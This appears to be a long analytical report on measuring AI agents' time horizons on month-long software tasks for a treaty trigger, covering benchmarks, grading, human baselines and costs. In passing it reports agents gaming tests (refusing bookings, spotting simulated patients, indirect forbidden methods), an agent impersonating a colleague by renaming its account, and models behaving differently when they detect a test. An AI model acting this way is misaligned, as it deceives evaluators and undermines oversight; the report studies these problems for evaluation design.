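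Two recent sets of programming tasks test whether an agent can keep building on its own earlier work, which is a large part of what makes a month-long project hard.

ChainSWE has 304 bugs from 54 software projects, arranged in 100 chains. Peng and colleagues report that average accuracy per bug was 58.9% when agents started each bug from code in which all the earlier bugs had correct fixes, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same system solved when it started from correct code.

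The agents' own earlier edits probably caused fewer than 48% of those failures, because an agent that solves a bug only some of the time could fail in one setting and pass in the other by chance. The fall in average accuracy is better evidence that earlier edits do harm, since chance should affect both settings about equally. A typical chain has only three bugs, so the benchmark shows damage from inherited mistakes but not how that damage grows over weeks.

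SWE-Milestone has 98 milestones from the development of seven software projects in five programming languages. People checked each milestone. When agents attempt the milestones separately, each from a correct copy of the code, they score about 80% or higher. When they work through a project continuously, the best score Peng and colleagues cite is 38.03%. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, one system's score fell from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% on continuous work.

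Blocked milestones alone could explain even a fall that large. SWE-Milestone has 14 milestones per project on average. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing each milestone it attempts, and a single failure blocks all the later ones. It would then complete only 27% of the milestones on average, less than the best score in the continuous setting. The scikit-learn result is harder to explain this way. At 93.2% per milestone, an agent would complete an average of 61% of a strict chain of 14. This comparison is crude, because it treats the scores as shares of milestones completed and assumes that scikit-learn has the average number. But real projects have looser dependencies than a strict chain, so blocked milestones would explain even less of the drop.

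Neither set can supply a treaty's tasks without changes. Task lengths are counted in bugs and milestones, so converting the scores into a time horizon would require timing people on the same chains. Both sets also draw on existing software projects. The later history of a public project such as scikit-learn contains the real solutions, and a model may have seen them in training.

### Does a long task test more than its parts?

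The first section explained why METR would not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Peng and colleagues propose a way to check how far a given long task suffers from this problem. Evaluators first divide the task into stages, each with its own test of success, and run the agent on every stage from a correct starting point. Multiplying the success rates gives the expected success on the whole task:

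P(expected) = q1 × q2 × … × qn

Each q is the chance of passing one stage when the earlier stages are already complete. Evaluators then let the same agent attempt the whole task without help and compare the two rates:

Γ = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

Peng and colleagues call Γ the horizon residual. In their example, an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of four repairs, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, Γ is 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its success rates on the separate repairs would predict. A value near zero means the long task was no harder than its stages combined. A negative value means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it noticed and corrected its mistakes.

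A positive residual can have several causes. Faulty earlier edits may have damaged the code, a long record of past work may have distracted the model, or the model may have lost track of the goal. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues, described by Peng and colleagues, separates two of these. The team kept the length and format of a model's earlier outputs the same and changed only how many errors they contained. The model was more accurate on the next step when there were fewer errors. So the length of the record was not the only problem, and early mistakes can make an agent worse at the work that follows.

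Designers of a treaty suite could use the residual to check whether a supposedly month-long task needs a month of connected work. If several strong models all have residuals near zero, the task may be little more than a bundle of short ones. The check is hard to apply because a month-long project usually has many valid solutions, and a correct starting point for stage seven in one solution may make no sense in another. It also needs many attempts. In the four-repair example, 20 tries at each repair and 20 at the whole task would give a 95% range for Γ of roughly 0 to 2.8, barely enough to show any effect. On a month-long task, an agent working at five times human speed would need about 33 hours for each full attempt.

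The same reasoning shows how much more reliable a model must become to go from week-long tasks (40 hours) to month-long ones (167 hours). Suppose, as a simplification, that a task consists of one-hour stages and that the model cannot recover from failing any of them. To complete half of all tasks, it must succeed at 98.3% of the stages in 40-hour tasks and 99.6% in 167-hour tasks. Its failure rate per hour therefore has to fall by a factor of four, from 1.7% to 0.4%.

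METR's results suggest that assuming a constant failure rate is too simple. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32, but METR found that it was a quarter to a sixth. So as tasks get longer, success falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so some long tasks are easy for a model that fails much shorter ones. Another is that agents sometimes recover from mistakes. A model may therefore reach a one-month horizon without becoming 99.6% reliable at one-hour tasks, and the parties to a treaty could not safely infer from a model's occasional failures on short tasks that a one-month horizon was still far away.

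### The software around the model

A long task also tests the scaffold, which has to keep notes and restart the agent after errors. Chen and colleagues report that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model finishes measurably longer tasks with a better scaffold.

METR's change of testing software in January 2026 provided some evidence of how the software affects measured time horizons. METR ran five models on its first suite in both its old system, Vivaria, and its new one, Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while OpenAI's o3 had 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, and METR considers the change of software a minor influence. Still, two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, had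 significantly higher success rates in Vivaria. METR suspects that its scaffold there, including the prompts, slightly improved their performance.

Nearly all of those tasks take a person less than a day. A scaffold has far more to keep track of over a week of work, so differences between scaffolds may well be larger. A treaty would have to specify who supplies the scaffold. A developer hoping for a low measured time horizon could submit a mediocre scaffold, and a standard scaffold would gradually fall behind the ones developers use themselves.

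### What exists at each length

The longest measured human times are well short of a month, and the table's figure for month-long tasks is an extrapolation from a 40-hour horizon with a slope of 0.6. The table leaves out ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone because their lengths are not in working hours.

| Length | Tasks | Human times | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day (8 to 30 hours) | 31 in TH1.1 | Measured for 5, estimated for 26 | Nearly saturated by early 2026; readings unreliable above 16 hours |
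| A week (40 hours) | The longer tasks added in TH2 | At least partly estimated | About 50%, from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon |
| A month (167 hours) | No public set with measured times appears to exist | None measured | About 22%, by extrapolation |

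## What does it take to build and grade a month-long task?

In an invented example of a month-long task, forty clinics share a booking system that runs on several servers. When a server fails, the system sometimes loses a booking or records it twice. The task is to redesign the system so that no single failure can cause either error, and to move five years of bookings into the new system while the clinics stay open. A skilled engineer who has never seen the code might need about a working month.

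Kwa and colleagues explain that each task in METR's HCAST collection consists of instructions, starter resources (mostly code, data and documentation) and a scoring function. The booking task needs the same parts, and all of them are harder to get right for a 167-hour task than for a two-hour one.

### The brief and the working environment

HCAST instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. That is enough for a two-hour task, because the builder can foresee most of the decisions the worker will face. A month-long task involves hundreds of decisions that nobody foresaw. For example, two bookings with the same surname, birth date and clinic might be duplicates or might be for twins. To write a brief that settled every such case, the builder would have to do much of the engineer's work in advance. If the brief leaves these cases open, competent engineers will deliver different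 systems, and the grader has to accept all the good ones.

At a real clinic, the engineer would ask a colleague. None of the tasks in METR's 2025 study involved other people or agents, so the builder would have to supply one. An actor could play the part, but an agent working at five times human speed would finish in about 33 hours without sleeping, so someone would have to be on call throughout. A language model is always available, but it may invent a policy or give away part of the solution. Either way, the builder has to write down what the colleague knows, and the people who do the human baselines need the same colleague.

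Simulated colleagues also give agents new ways to go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A grader that checked only the final result would record an ordinary failure and miss the altered account, which might be the more serious problem in a real company.

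The data take work too, because the builder can't use real patients' records. A program has to generate five years of bookings, including misspelled names, closed clinics and half-finished entries. If one simple rule produces all the errors, an agent can find it and clean the data in an afternoon. A two-hour task usually needs only a small sample, which the builder can check by eye.

### Writing the hidden tests

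The main test is a program that the worker never sees. It sends in simulated bookings, shuts down servers at random moments and compares the system's final records with its own list. The engineer may have rebuilt everything inside the system, so the program can check only what goes in and what comes out. The brief therefore has to specify the format in which the system receives and returns bookings. Kwa and colleagues list this as a general drawback of automatic scoring, because restricting the format of a solution makes a task less open-ended.

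Detecting rare faults requires long tests. If a faulty design loses a booking in one shutdown out of 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 shutdowns to have a 95% chance of producing at least one loss.

The builder also has to check the grading program. To see whether it catches bad work, the builder can plant a single fault in each of many copies of a correct system. Finding out whether it rejects good work is harder, because that takes several correct solutions that differ from one another. Producing ten takes 20 hours of labour for a two-hour task, but would take ten working months for the booking task. The builder will therefore probably have only two or three, and the program could wrongly fail an unusual but valid design.

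### Trials, repair and release

Kwa and colleagues had someone complete each task at least once from the instructions provided, to confirm that it was possible. Such trials also show where the brief misleads people. With a two-hour task, the builder can watch one person try it in the morning, rewrite the brief and have someone else try it in the afternoon, so five rounds take a few days. The booking task takes a month per round, so five rounds take five months. If the leading horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 2.6-fold in that time.

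Trials don't catch every fault, even in short tasks. When METR moved from its first suite to TH1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and updated 53 others. It changed the definition of 40 of those 53 tasks and the human time for 26, including 13 where it changed both. People had already attempted most of these tasks, and many models had run on them. A month-long task has far more parts that could be faulty and will have had far fewer attempts.

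AI agents can speed up the search for mechanical faults, such as a missing password or a database that crashes on the second day. But a builder who sees where they struggle may adjust the task to the models' weaknesses, perhaps without meaning to. To avoid this, Kwa and colleagues wrote their shortest tasks before running any model on them. For the booking task, someone other than the builder could run the agents and report only what was broken.

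At release, the builder freezes a copy of everything the task depends on, including the software packages, the colleague's list of facts and the tests. A two-hour task may depend on only a handful of packages, but the booking system might depend on hundreds, and an update to any one of them could make the task easier or impossible.

### Checking that the task does not split

Moving the old bookings could turn into 40 separate jobs, one per clinic. If the clinics' data are similar, the last 39 jobs add human hours without adding difficulty. A developer can run many copies of an agent at once, so a model with a short horizon could finish this part of the project. The result could then trigger a halt for the wrong reason. To prevent this, the builder could cut the number of clinics or have patients attend several of them, so that a change to one clinic's records affects the others.

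A direct way to look for this problem is to give the whole project to a team. Let T be the time one person needs and s the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. If n people can divide the rest perfectly, the team's time is:

T(n) = T × (s + (1 − s)/n)

If four engineers finish the 167-hour project in 125 hours, then s is two-thirds and the longest connected stretch of work is about 111 hours. The true stretch may be shorter, because the formula counts time lost to coordination as sequential work. Hiring four engineers for three weeks is expensive, but a builder could run the same comparison with four copies of an agent.

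Wang and colleagues define a long-horizon task as one whose outcome depends materially on keeping track of earlier work, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors. Another test follows from this definition. The builder can erase an agent's notes at regular intervals, leave the project files in place and see whether the agent succeeds less often. If it doesn't, the task may not require much memory. The task might still be connected, since the dependencies can lie in the code itself. Comparing the whole task with its separate stages, as described in the previous section, is a better way to detect those dependencies.

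Counting an agent's steps can't replace these tests, because a long log may only mean that the agent did badly. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a 20-operation task to 80 operations.

### Easy grading against realism

The hidden tests make the booking task easy to grade, but training improves this kind of checkable work fastest, as the previous section explained. A developer can train a model for the task without seeing it, by breaking some booking systems of its own and writing tests for the repairs. To keep a gradable task from overstating a model's ability, the builder has to make it more realistic than the developers' own training exercises, and the developers have much larger budgets.

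Recent progress fits this account. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A fourth, WeirdML V2, uses a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It shows no speed-up, though it has too little early data to settle the matter. METR's conclusions have also become more qualified. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on one optimisation task and information from Anthropic.

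METR's original paper scored tasks on 16 messiness factors, which are features of real work that tidy tasks leave out. Several apply to the booking project, such as an environment that changes by itself, mistakes that can't be undone, and no way to check one's score along the way. None of the paper's tasks scored above 8 out of 16. As noted in the first section, among tasks of the same length, each extra messiness point went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of length near the horizon lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points, so three extra messiness points would lower it about as much as tripling the task's length, for example from one working week to three.

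That conversion is rough because it combines a messiness effect measured on 2025 models with the slope of a 2026 model, and because messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation in success that task length left unexplained. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the penalty may not apply to other generations of models. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier half.

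Making a task messier does not reliably make it harder for a model. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time, up from 34%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those words, failed to find them and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. Scrambling the clinics' documents in the same way could double the task's human time and make it easier for a model.

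Another approach is to keep the task and change the grading. In follow-up work to the 2025 paper, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. Code that no maintainer would accept can still pass every test.

Data from inside the companies suggest that the gap was still large in 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares published figures on AI use at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. For the leading models on 1 September, the extrapolated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares similar models.

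Some of that gap could come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the requests were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 85% of the time. To reach 80% overall, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the possible requests. With a slope of 0.6, this alone would make the 80% horizon five times shorter, which would still leave a nearly sevenfold gap to explain.

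### Partial credit and human judges

Suppose an agent redesigns the booking system well but transfers the old records badly. A pass-or-fail grade discards most of what the evaluators could learn from a run that took 33 hours. Partial credit keeps that information but changes what the horizon means. When Kwa and colleagues used continuous scores, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours, because an average score of 50% is easier to reach than matching a person half the time. Partial credit can also reward work that is useless to the clinics, such as a system that is 99.9% correct but loses one booking in 1,000.

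Evaluators could report partial scores for research and base the trigger on passes alone, but they would still need a pass mark. In HCAST, the pass mark is the score that the human baseliners were trying to reach. The booking task could instead use the average result of people who had worked on it for a month, as RE-Bench does with eight-hour attempts. Two or three people would then determine the pass mark, and one unusually good engineer could raise it a lot.

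Human judges can assess what the hidden tests miss, such as whether another engineer could maintain the new system, but judges disagree with one another. For the repairs to METR's own code that the first section described, reviewers gave 0 for work that needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed small changes before use, 0.75 if it was usable with minor blemishes and 1 if it was ready. Kwa and colleagues found correlations of 88% to 91% between scores from different maintainers of the code, but only 50% to 60% among outside contractors. The difference is large, though the experiment covered just a handful of repairs.

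Averaging several judges helps. If the correlation between any two judges is r, the reliability of the average of k judges is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For r = 0.55, it takes eight contractors to reach a reliability of 0.9, about that of a single maintainer. But averaging removes only independent disagreements. If all eight judges trained in the same tradition and dislike an unfamiliar design, their average will be consistent but unfair to that design.

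An invented booking system has no maintainers to judge the work. The natural judges would be the builder and the engineers who spent a month on it for the human baselines, because they know it best. But they would already have a preferred solution, and a rival state might not accept a panel made up of one side's contractors.

Judging a month of work takes a long time. In METR's experiment, contractors took about 89 minutes to make a repair and eight minutes, or 9% as long, to score one. Maintainers took three and a half minutes to score one. If the same proportions hold for the booking task, a contractor would need 15 hours to judge one attempt and a maintainer between six and seven. A panel of eight contractors would spend 120 hours in total, nearly three-quarters of the time the project itself takes.

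Evaluators can reduce the judges' work by running the hidden tests first and sending the judges only the systems that pass. If 30% pass, the judges would have 70% less to read. This works only if the tests don't fail good work, and the builder is less able to check for that kind of error than for any other.

### Reward hacking over a long run

An agent could pass the booking tests by refusing all new bookings whenever a server seems likely to fail, because the system would then never lose a booking it had accepted. This might be reward hacking or just poor design, and deciding which requires judging what the clinics wanted. The agent could also recognise the simulated patients by their regular names and treat them differently from everyone else, which is plainly reward hacking.

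Automatic checks miss some cheating even in short tasks. One RE-Bench task asks for a text model built without certain operations, including division. According to Kwa and colleagues, models sometimes used forbidden methods indirectly, in ways no automatic check could detect. The effect on their results was negligible, but a suite with few tasks near its trigger length is more sensitive to such cheating. If a model passes 40% of the tasks near that length honestly and a tenth of the rest by cheating, its pass rate rises to 46%. At a slope of 0.6, that makes the measured horizon about a third longer.

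METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and agree on any changes to their scores. Reviewing becomes much harder as the logs get longer. Wang and colleagues mention runs of a simulated vending business that exceed 20 million tokens (short pieces of text). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 1,000 hours, or six working months, to read one. They left seven logs of more than 200,000 characters out of their own study because nobody could read them in one pass, and those logs were only about 1/400 as long as the vending runs.

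Reviewers will have to choose which parts of the log to read, and the error that caused a failure often occurs long before the end. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In a 33-hour attempt at the booking task, these figures would put the error at about hour six and its visible result some 22 hours later. The runs in the study were far shorter and the errors were mostly unintentional, so the timing of a deliberate hack could differ. But in 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the failure, which suggests that an independent model reading the log during the run could catch many errors.

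### Running the whole suite

METR first gets access to the model and tries it on a small development set of tasks, which staff use to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then start six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. These would in theory finish in about a day, but some have to start again because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Staff also check for reward hacks and for runs that ended because the token budget was too small. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

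Staff tune the scaffold on a development set, and the tasks in it can't count towards the result. When the test uses month-long tasks, the development set needs long tasks too, or the scaffold will suit short work. Staff therefore need extra long tasks just for tuning, and each change to the scaffold takes another day and a half to test.

Restarts also become more common as tasks get longer. If the agent works at five times human speed and the infrastructure has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, failures interrupt 0.4% of runs on two-hour tasks, which take the agent 24 minutes, and 29% of runs on month-long tasks. Saving the state at intervals avoids starting over, but the saved copy has to include the servers, the simulated colleague and everything the agent has already sent. Wang and colleagues note that in current frameworks a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed,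 including payments.

A crash can also be mistaken for a result. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. They detected this with a plain text search, which evaluators could easily add to their own checks.

Running each month-long task six times is hard to justify. In METR's 2025 study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as a human expert paid $143.61 an hour. A tenth of a month's pay at that rate is about $2,400, which the table uses as the cost of a run. The table assumes 125 tasks near the horizon and the pattern METR found for GPT-5, which always solved a third of tasks, never solved a third and sometimes solved the rest. For simplicity, it treats the last group as solved half the time.

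| Runs per task | Total runs | Cost of running | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | $0.3 million | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 250 | $0.6 million | 4.1 points |
| 6 | 750 | $1.8 million | 3.8 points |

Running each task six times instead of once costs six times as much and removes only about 15% of the error. Two runs per task may be the best compromise, because a difference between their results can alert reviewers to a crash or a hack.

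Human grading would then be the slowest part. If each of 250 finished projects took a contractor 15 hours to grade, the total would be 3,750 hours, more than a working month for a team of 20. Judges who knew the code as well as its maintainers do could finish in about half that time, at six or seven hours per project.

### Access to the internet

An engineer on the booking project would use the internet every day to read documentation, download packages and look up error messages. An agent with the same access could also act on real websites in unintended ways. Wang and colleagues point out that a false assumption can lead to a change in an outside system that can't be undone by restoring a checkpoint.

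Long tasks make this risk worse. If an unintended action is equally likely in every hour's worth of work, a month-long task carries more than 80 times the risk of a two-hour one. Another reason to avoid live access is that it lets answers leak in and task details leak out.

The usual substitute for the live web is a stored copy of part of it. For a two-hour task, the builder can predict most of what a worker will look up. If a worker makes three lookups an hour and the copy contains 99% of the pages people want, the worker has a 94% chance of finding every page they need in a two-hour task. In a 167-hour task, with about 500 lookups, that chance is below 1%, and the worker can expect about five pages to be missing. One of them might be the only page that explains an obscure database error. The people who set the human baselines have to use the same copy, or their times will be for an easier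 task.

A stored copy of the web also leaves out the parts that respond. The engineer can't ask a question on a forum, open an account with a hosting company, or report a bug to a package's developers and wait for a fix. Builders can simulate some of these services, but each simulation is another program to write and maintain, and it will work properly only in situations its author anticipated. A capable model may also notice that the websites are fake and behave differently than it would on real ones.

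There are compromises between a stored copy of websites and full internet access. A filter could let the agent read approved sites and block it from sending anything, though many sites need some input before they show a page. A person could approve each outgoing request, but an agent working through the night would spend much of its time waiting, and the approver's decisions would become part of the test.

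A stored copy of the websites would let both sides of a treaty rerun the booking task under the same conditions. Live websites change, so two laboratories that ran the task three months apart would be giving their models somewhat different tasks. However, a stored copy is a closed environment, and the horizon measured in it could be too low for a model that is good at finding help online.

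## What does it cost to time people for weeks, and can estimates replace timing?

Builders need to know how long a month-long task takes a person before they can use it to measure a time horizon. METR found most of its task lengths by paying people to do the work, a process that suits short jobs. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

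### How METR collects a baseline

Most of the contractors Kwa and colleagues timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task, plus bonuses for success and speed, and recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task usually had about four attempts.

About 460 attempts at HCAST tasks produced 286 usable successes. METR leaves failures out when it calculates a task's length, partly because it would need many more attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with time spent. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lack of expertise, boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme added to these failures, because contractors who guessed quickly or gave up could move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

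Ignoring failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. METR's web page on time horizons describes a bias in the opposite direction, because contractors who are new to the work probably take longer than professionals who do it as their job. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

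METR combines the times from successful attempts with a geometric mean because they are roughly log-normal, so taking twice as long as the typical person is about as common as taking half as long. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts models' success better than an ordinary average. The choice of average could matter a good deal near a trigger. If three people finish a task in 100, 150 and 300 hours, the ordinary average is 183 hours and the geometric mean is 165, so they fall on opposite sides of a working month.

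### The bill for a month

Five attempts at each of just three month-long tasks would take 2,505 hours, about as long as all the baselines in the original study combined. The table prices this time at $143.61 an hour, Kwa and colleagues' rate for a human expert.

| Tasks to time | One attempt each | Five attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| One week-long task (40 hours) | $5,700 | $28,700 |
| One month-long task (167 hours) | $24,000 | $120,000 |
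| 125 month-long tasks | $3.0 million | $15.0 million |

At $100 an hour, five attempts would cost $20,000 for the week-long task and $83,500 for the month-long one.

The table assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only 40% do, five successes take 12.5 attempts on average, and a month-long task costs about $300,000, assuming failed attempts last as long as successful ones. Builders therefore have a financial reason to make tasks forgiving. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, partly to keep baselines cheap. A month-long task in which one error in the third week ruined the whole attempt would be more realistic, but each such error would waste more than $11,000 of the worker's time.

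### People who can spare a month

A government could find $15 million, but finding the people would be harder. Five attempts at each of 125 month-long tasks add up to about 52 person-years of work. That work needs skilled people who are free for a month at a time, and most of them have jobs. Freelancers between contracts could start sooner, but they may be faster or slower than the professionals a treaty's drafters have in mind.

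Evaluators would also be tempted to give the hardest tasks to the strongest people, since each failed attempt costs $24,000. METR's existing data may contain this bias, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the records needed to test for it. If it does, the recorded lengths of the long tasks are too short relative to those of the easy tasks, and the measured horizons of the best models are too low.

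Some participants will leave before they finish. If each has a 5% chance of leaving in any week, about 19% will leave during a working month. Random departures would only add to the cost. But people who are doing badly have more reason to leave, so the times of those who stay would understate how long the task takes.

Pay is also hard to design. Hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry, while a fixed fee gives someone who is stuck in the third week a reason to quit. METR's mixture of pay and bonuses may have distorted results even over eight hours. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors themselves, using the same method as for models. They expected about eight hours, the longest METR would pay for, but got about an hour and a half. They think the figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up.

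Participants must also work without AI, or a task's length will depend on which model helped them. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a language model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At the same ratio, a task that took 167 hours with Opus 4.6 would take 92 with Fable 5. Some of METR's early data have this problem, because people doing the RE-Bench tasks had access to AI tools.

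Enforcing the ban would mean checking 835 hours of recordings for five attempts at one month-long task, and a screen recording wouldn't show someone using a phone. The ban may also distort the times. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. An engineer who has relied on an AI assistant for years may now be slower at this without one, so the same task could get a longer human time in 2027 than it would have in 2023.

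Cotra doubts that one person's working time is the right measure for such long projects. Few people could usefully share an hour of debugging, but most month-long software projects can be divided into parts, and a team is often the fastest way to finish one. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed using the calendar time a large team needs, as a better guide to a task's intrinsic difficulty. This would produce results sooner but might cost more. If five engineers finished the 167-hour project in 50 hours, they would be paid for 250 hours of work, about 50% more than one person. The task's measured length would also fall from 167 hours to 50, so a treaty that used team time would need a different trigger.

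### How wrong are the human times?

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, described in the second section, accounted for the uncertainty in task lengths that were based on few attempts or, for tasks nobody completed, on rough estimates. This widened the intervals around models' horizons by only 14%.

A calculation for a month-long suite gives a similarly modest effect. METR's estimate that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.24 doublings. If the errors on different tasks are independent, they shrink when averaged over many tasks. With 125 tasks near the horizon and a slope of 0.6, chance in which tasks the model passes already gives a standard error of 0.30 doublings. With k timed attempts per task, the total is:

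standard error = √(0.30² + 1.24² / (125 × k))

The table converts this into a 95% range for the horizon. Its first row uses METR's figure that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

| Source of each task's length | Cost of timing 125 tasks | 95% range, either way |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's estimate | none | factor of 1.56 |
| One timed attempt | $3.0 million | factor of 1.54 |
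| Five timed attempts | $15.0 million | factor of 1.51 |

Four extra attempts per task cost $12 million and barely narrow the range, so the money would be better spent on more tasks. Some repeat attempts are still necessary, because a task needs another attempt when the first one fails, and because analysts must know how much people's times differ to correct the upward bias that noisy task lengths cause.

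If errors are independent, as this calculation assumes, estimates look almost as good as timing. But the more serious errors affect every task in the same direction. They could come from hiring unusually fast people, banning tools that everyone normally uses, or ignoring failures. Adding more tasks doesn't average these errors out, which is why a shared error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

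The treatment of failures is one such shared error. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish in 120, 160 and 200 hours, and two give up after 250. METR's method uses only the three successes and estimates the task's length at 157 hours. If the other two would each have needed at least 250 hours, the geometric mean for all five is at least 189 hours. Under a one-month trigger, a model whose horizon equals the task's length would be allowed under the first estimate and stopped under the second.

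*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses human failures differently. It plots the success rates of people and of a model against task length and finds where the two curves cross, which is the longest task at which the model is still more reliable than the people. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people is appealing because nobody expects people to succeed every time either. But when the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in one can move the crossing point a long way. The human curve also reflects METR's pay scheme, so a trigger based on the crossing could depend on how hard a group of contractors had tried.

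Errors in human time affect the growth rate of METR's 50% horizon much less than they affect the horizon itself. If every task takes twice as long as recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the time between doublings stays the same. This is why the doubling time barely moved in the reanalysis. Such errors matter fairly little to a forecaster, but they matter more for a halt trigger, which compares one model's horizon with a fixed number of hours. At the pace reported in November 2026, counting failures, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%, would make a model cross the trigger one to two months earlier. An error of a factor of 2.3 shared by all tasks would move the crossing by more than four months in either direction.

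### Estimates, trial runs and project records

An expert needs only an afternoon to read a task and estimate how long it would take. If METR's accuracy figures hold for month-long tasks, two independent estimates are more informative than one timed attempt, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But METR had measured times for only five tasks of eight hours or more, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate estimates would be for month-long tasks. Estimates from several experts also aren't independent when the experts all read the same brief and overlook the same difficulty.

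Estimates can distort the growth rate of time horizons, which seems fairly safe from errors in measured times. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repairs to public software projects, which people sorted into four groups by how long they expected each to take. Kwa and colleagues computed horizons from these estimates and found that the horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One possible reason is that the estimates are for maintainers who know the code. They may understate a contractor's time more on easy repairs than on hard ones, which would make hard repairs seem longer relative to easy ones and progress look faster.

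A second substitute is the time a tester takes in a trial run to check the task's quality. METR uses these times for some tasks that lack reliable baselines. For a month-long task, the tester has to spend the month anyway, so recording the time adds no work. But the time can be too short if the tester is a colleague of the builder and already knows the intended solution, or too long if the tester loses days to a broken database. If the builder rewrites the brief afterwards, the time applies to an earlier version of the task.

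The builder could avoid most of these faults by hiring an outsider for the last trial, recording the screen, subtracting the hours lost to repairs and repeating any part of the task that later changed. The trial would then be close to an ordinary baseline. For most month-long tasks, it may be the only baseline anybody pays for. By the calculation above, one baseline per task is nearly enough if no error affects the whole suite.

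Company records cover many month-long projects, but they mostly show the time taken by people who already knew the code. METR's maintainers were much faster than contractors at repairs to METR's own code. Kwa and colleagues found that models' success rates on those repairs fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A suite that took its task lengths from company timesheets would therefore underestimate both those lengths and models' time horizons.

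Other records give a task's fastest time or its price instead of its typical time. Cybench, a set of security puzzles, lists how long the first competitor to solve each one took. If competitors vary in speed as much as METR's contractors do, the fastest of 100 would take only about an eighth of the typical time. SWE-Lancer lists what clients paid for each of 1,400 freelance jobs, a little over $700 on average. That could mean five hours of work at $143.61 an hour or 14 hours at $50.

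Another problem is that many people now work with AI, and timesheets from recent projects don't show how much of the work a model did. Older records avoid this problem, but models are more likely to have trained on the finished projects.

### Inferring length from models' results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, infer how long a task takes people from which models can solve it. They gathered results for many models on METR's 170 original tasks and on four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. About half of the possible pairs of model and task had a result. They then applied item response theory, a method that exam boards use to find out how hard each question is:

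P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates θ, b and a from the models' passes and fails, without using any human times. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high b.

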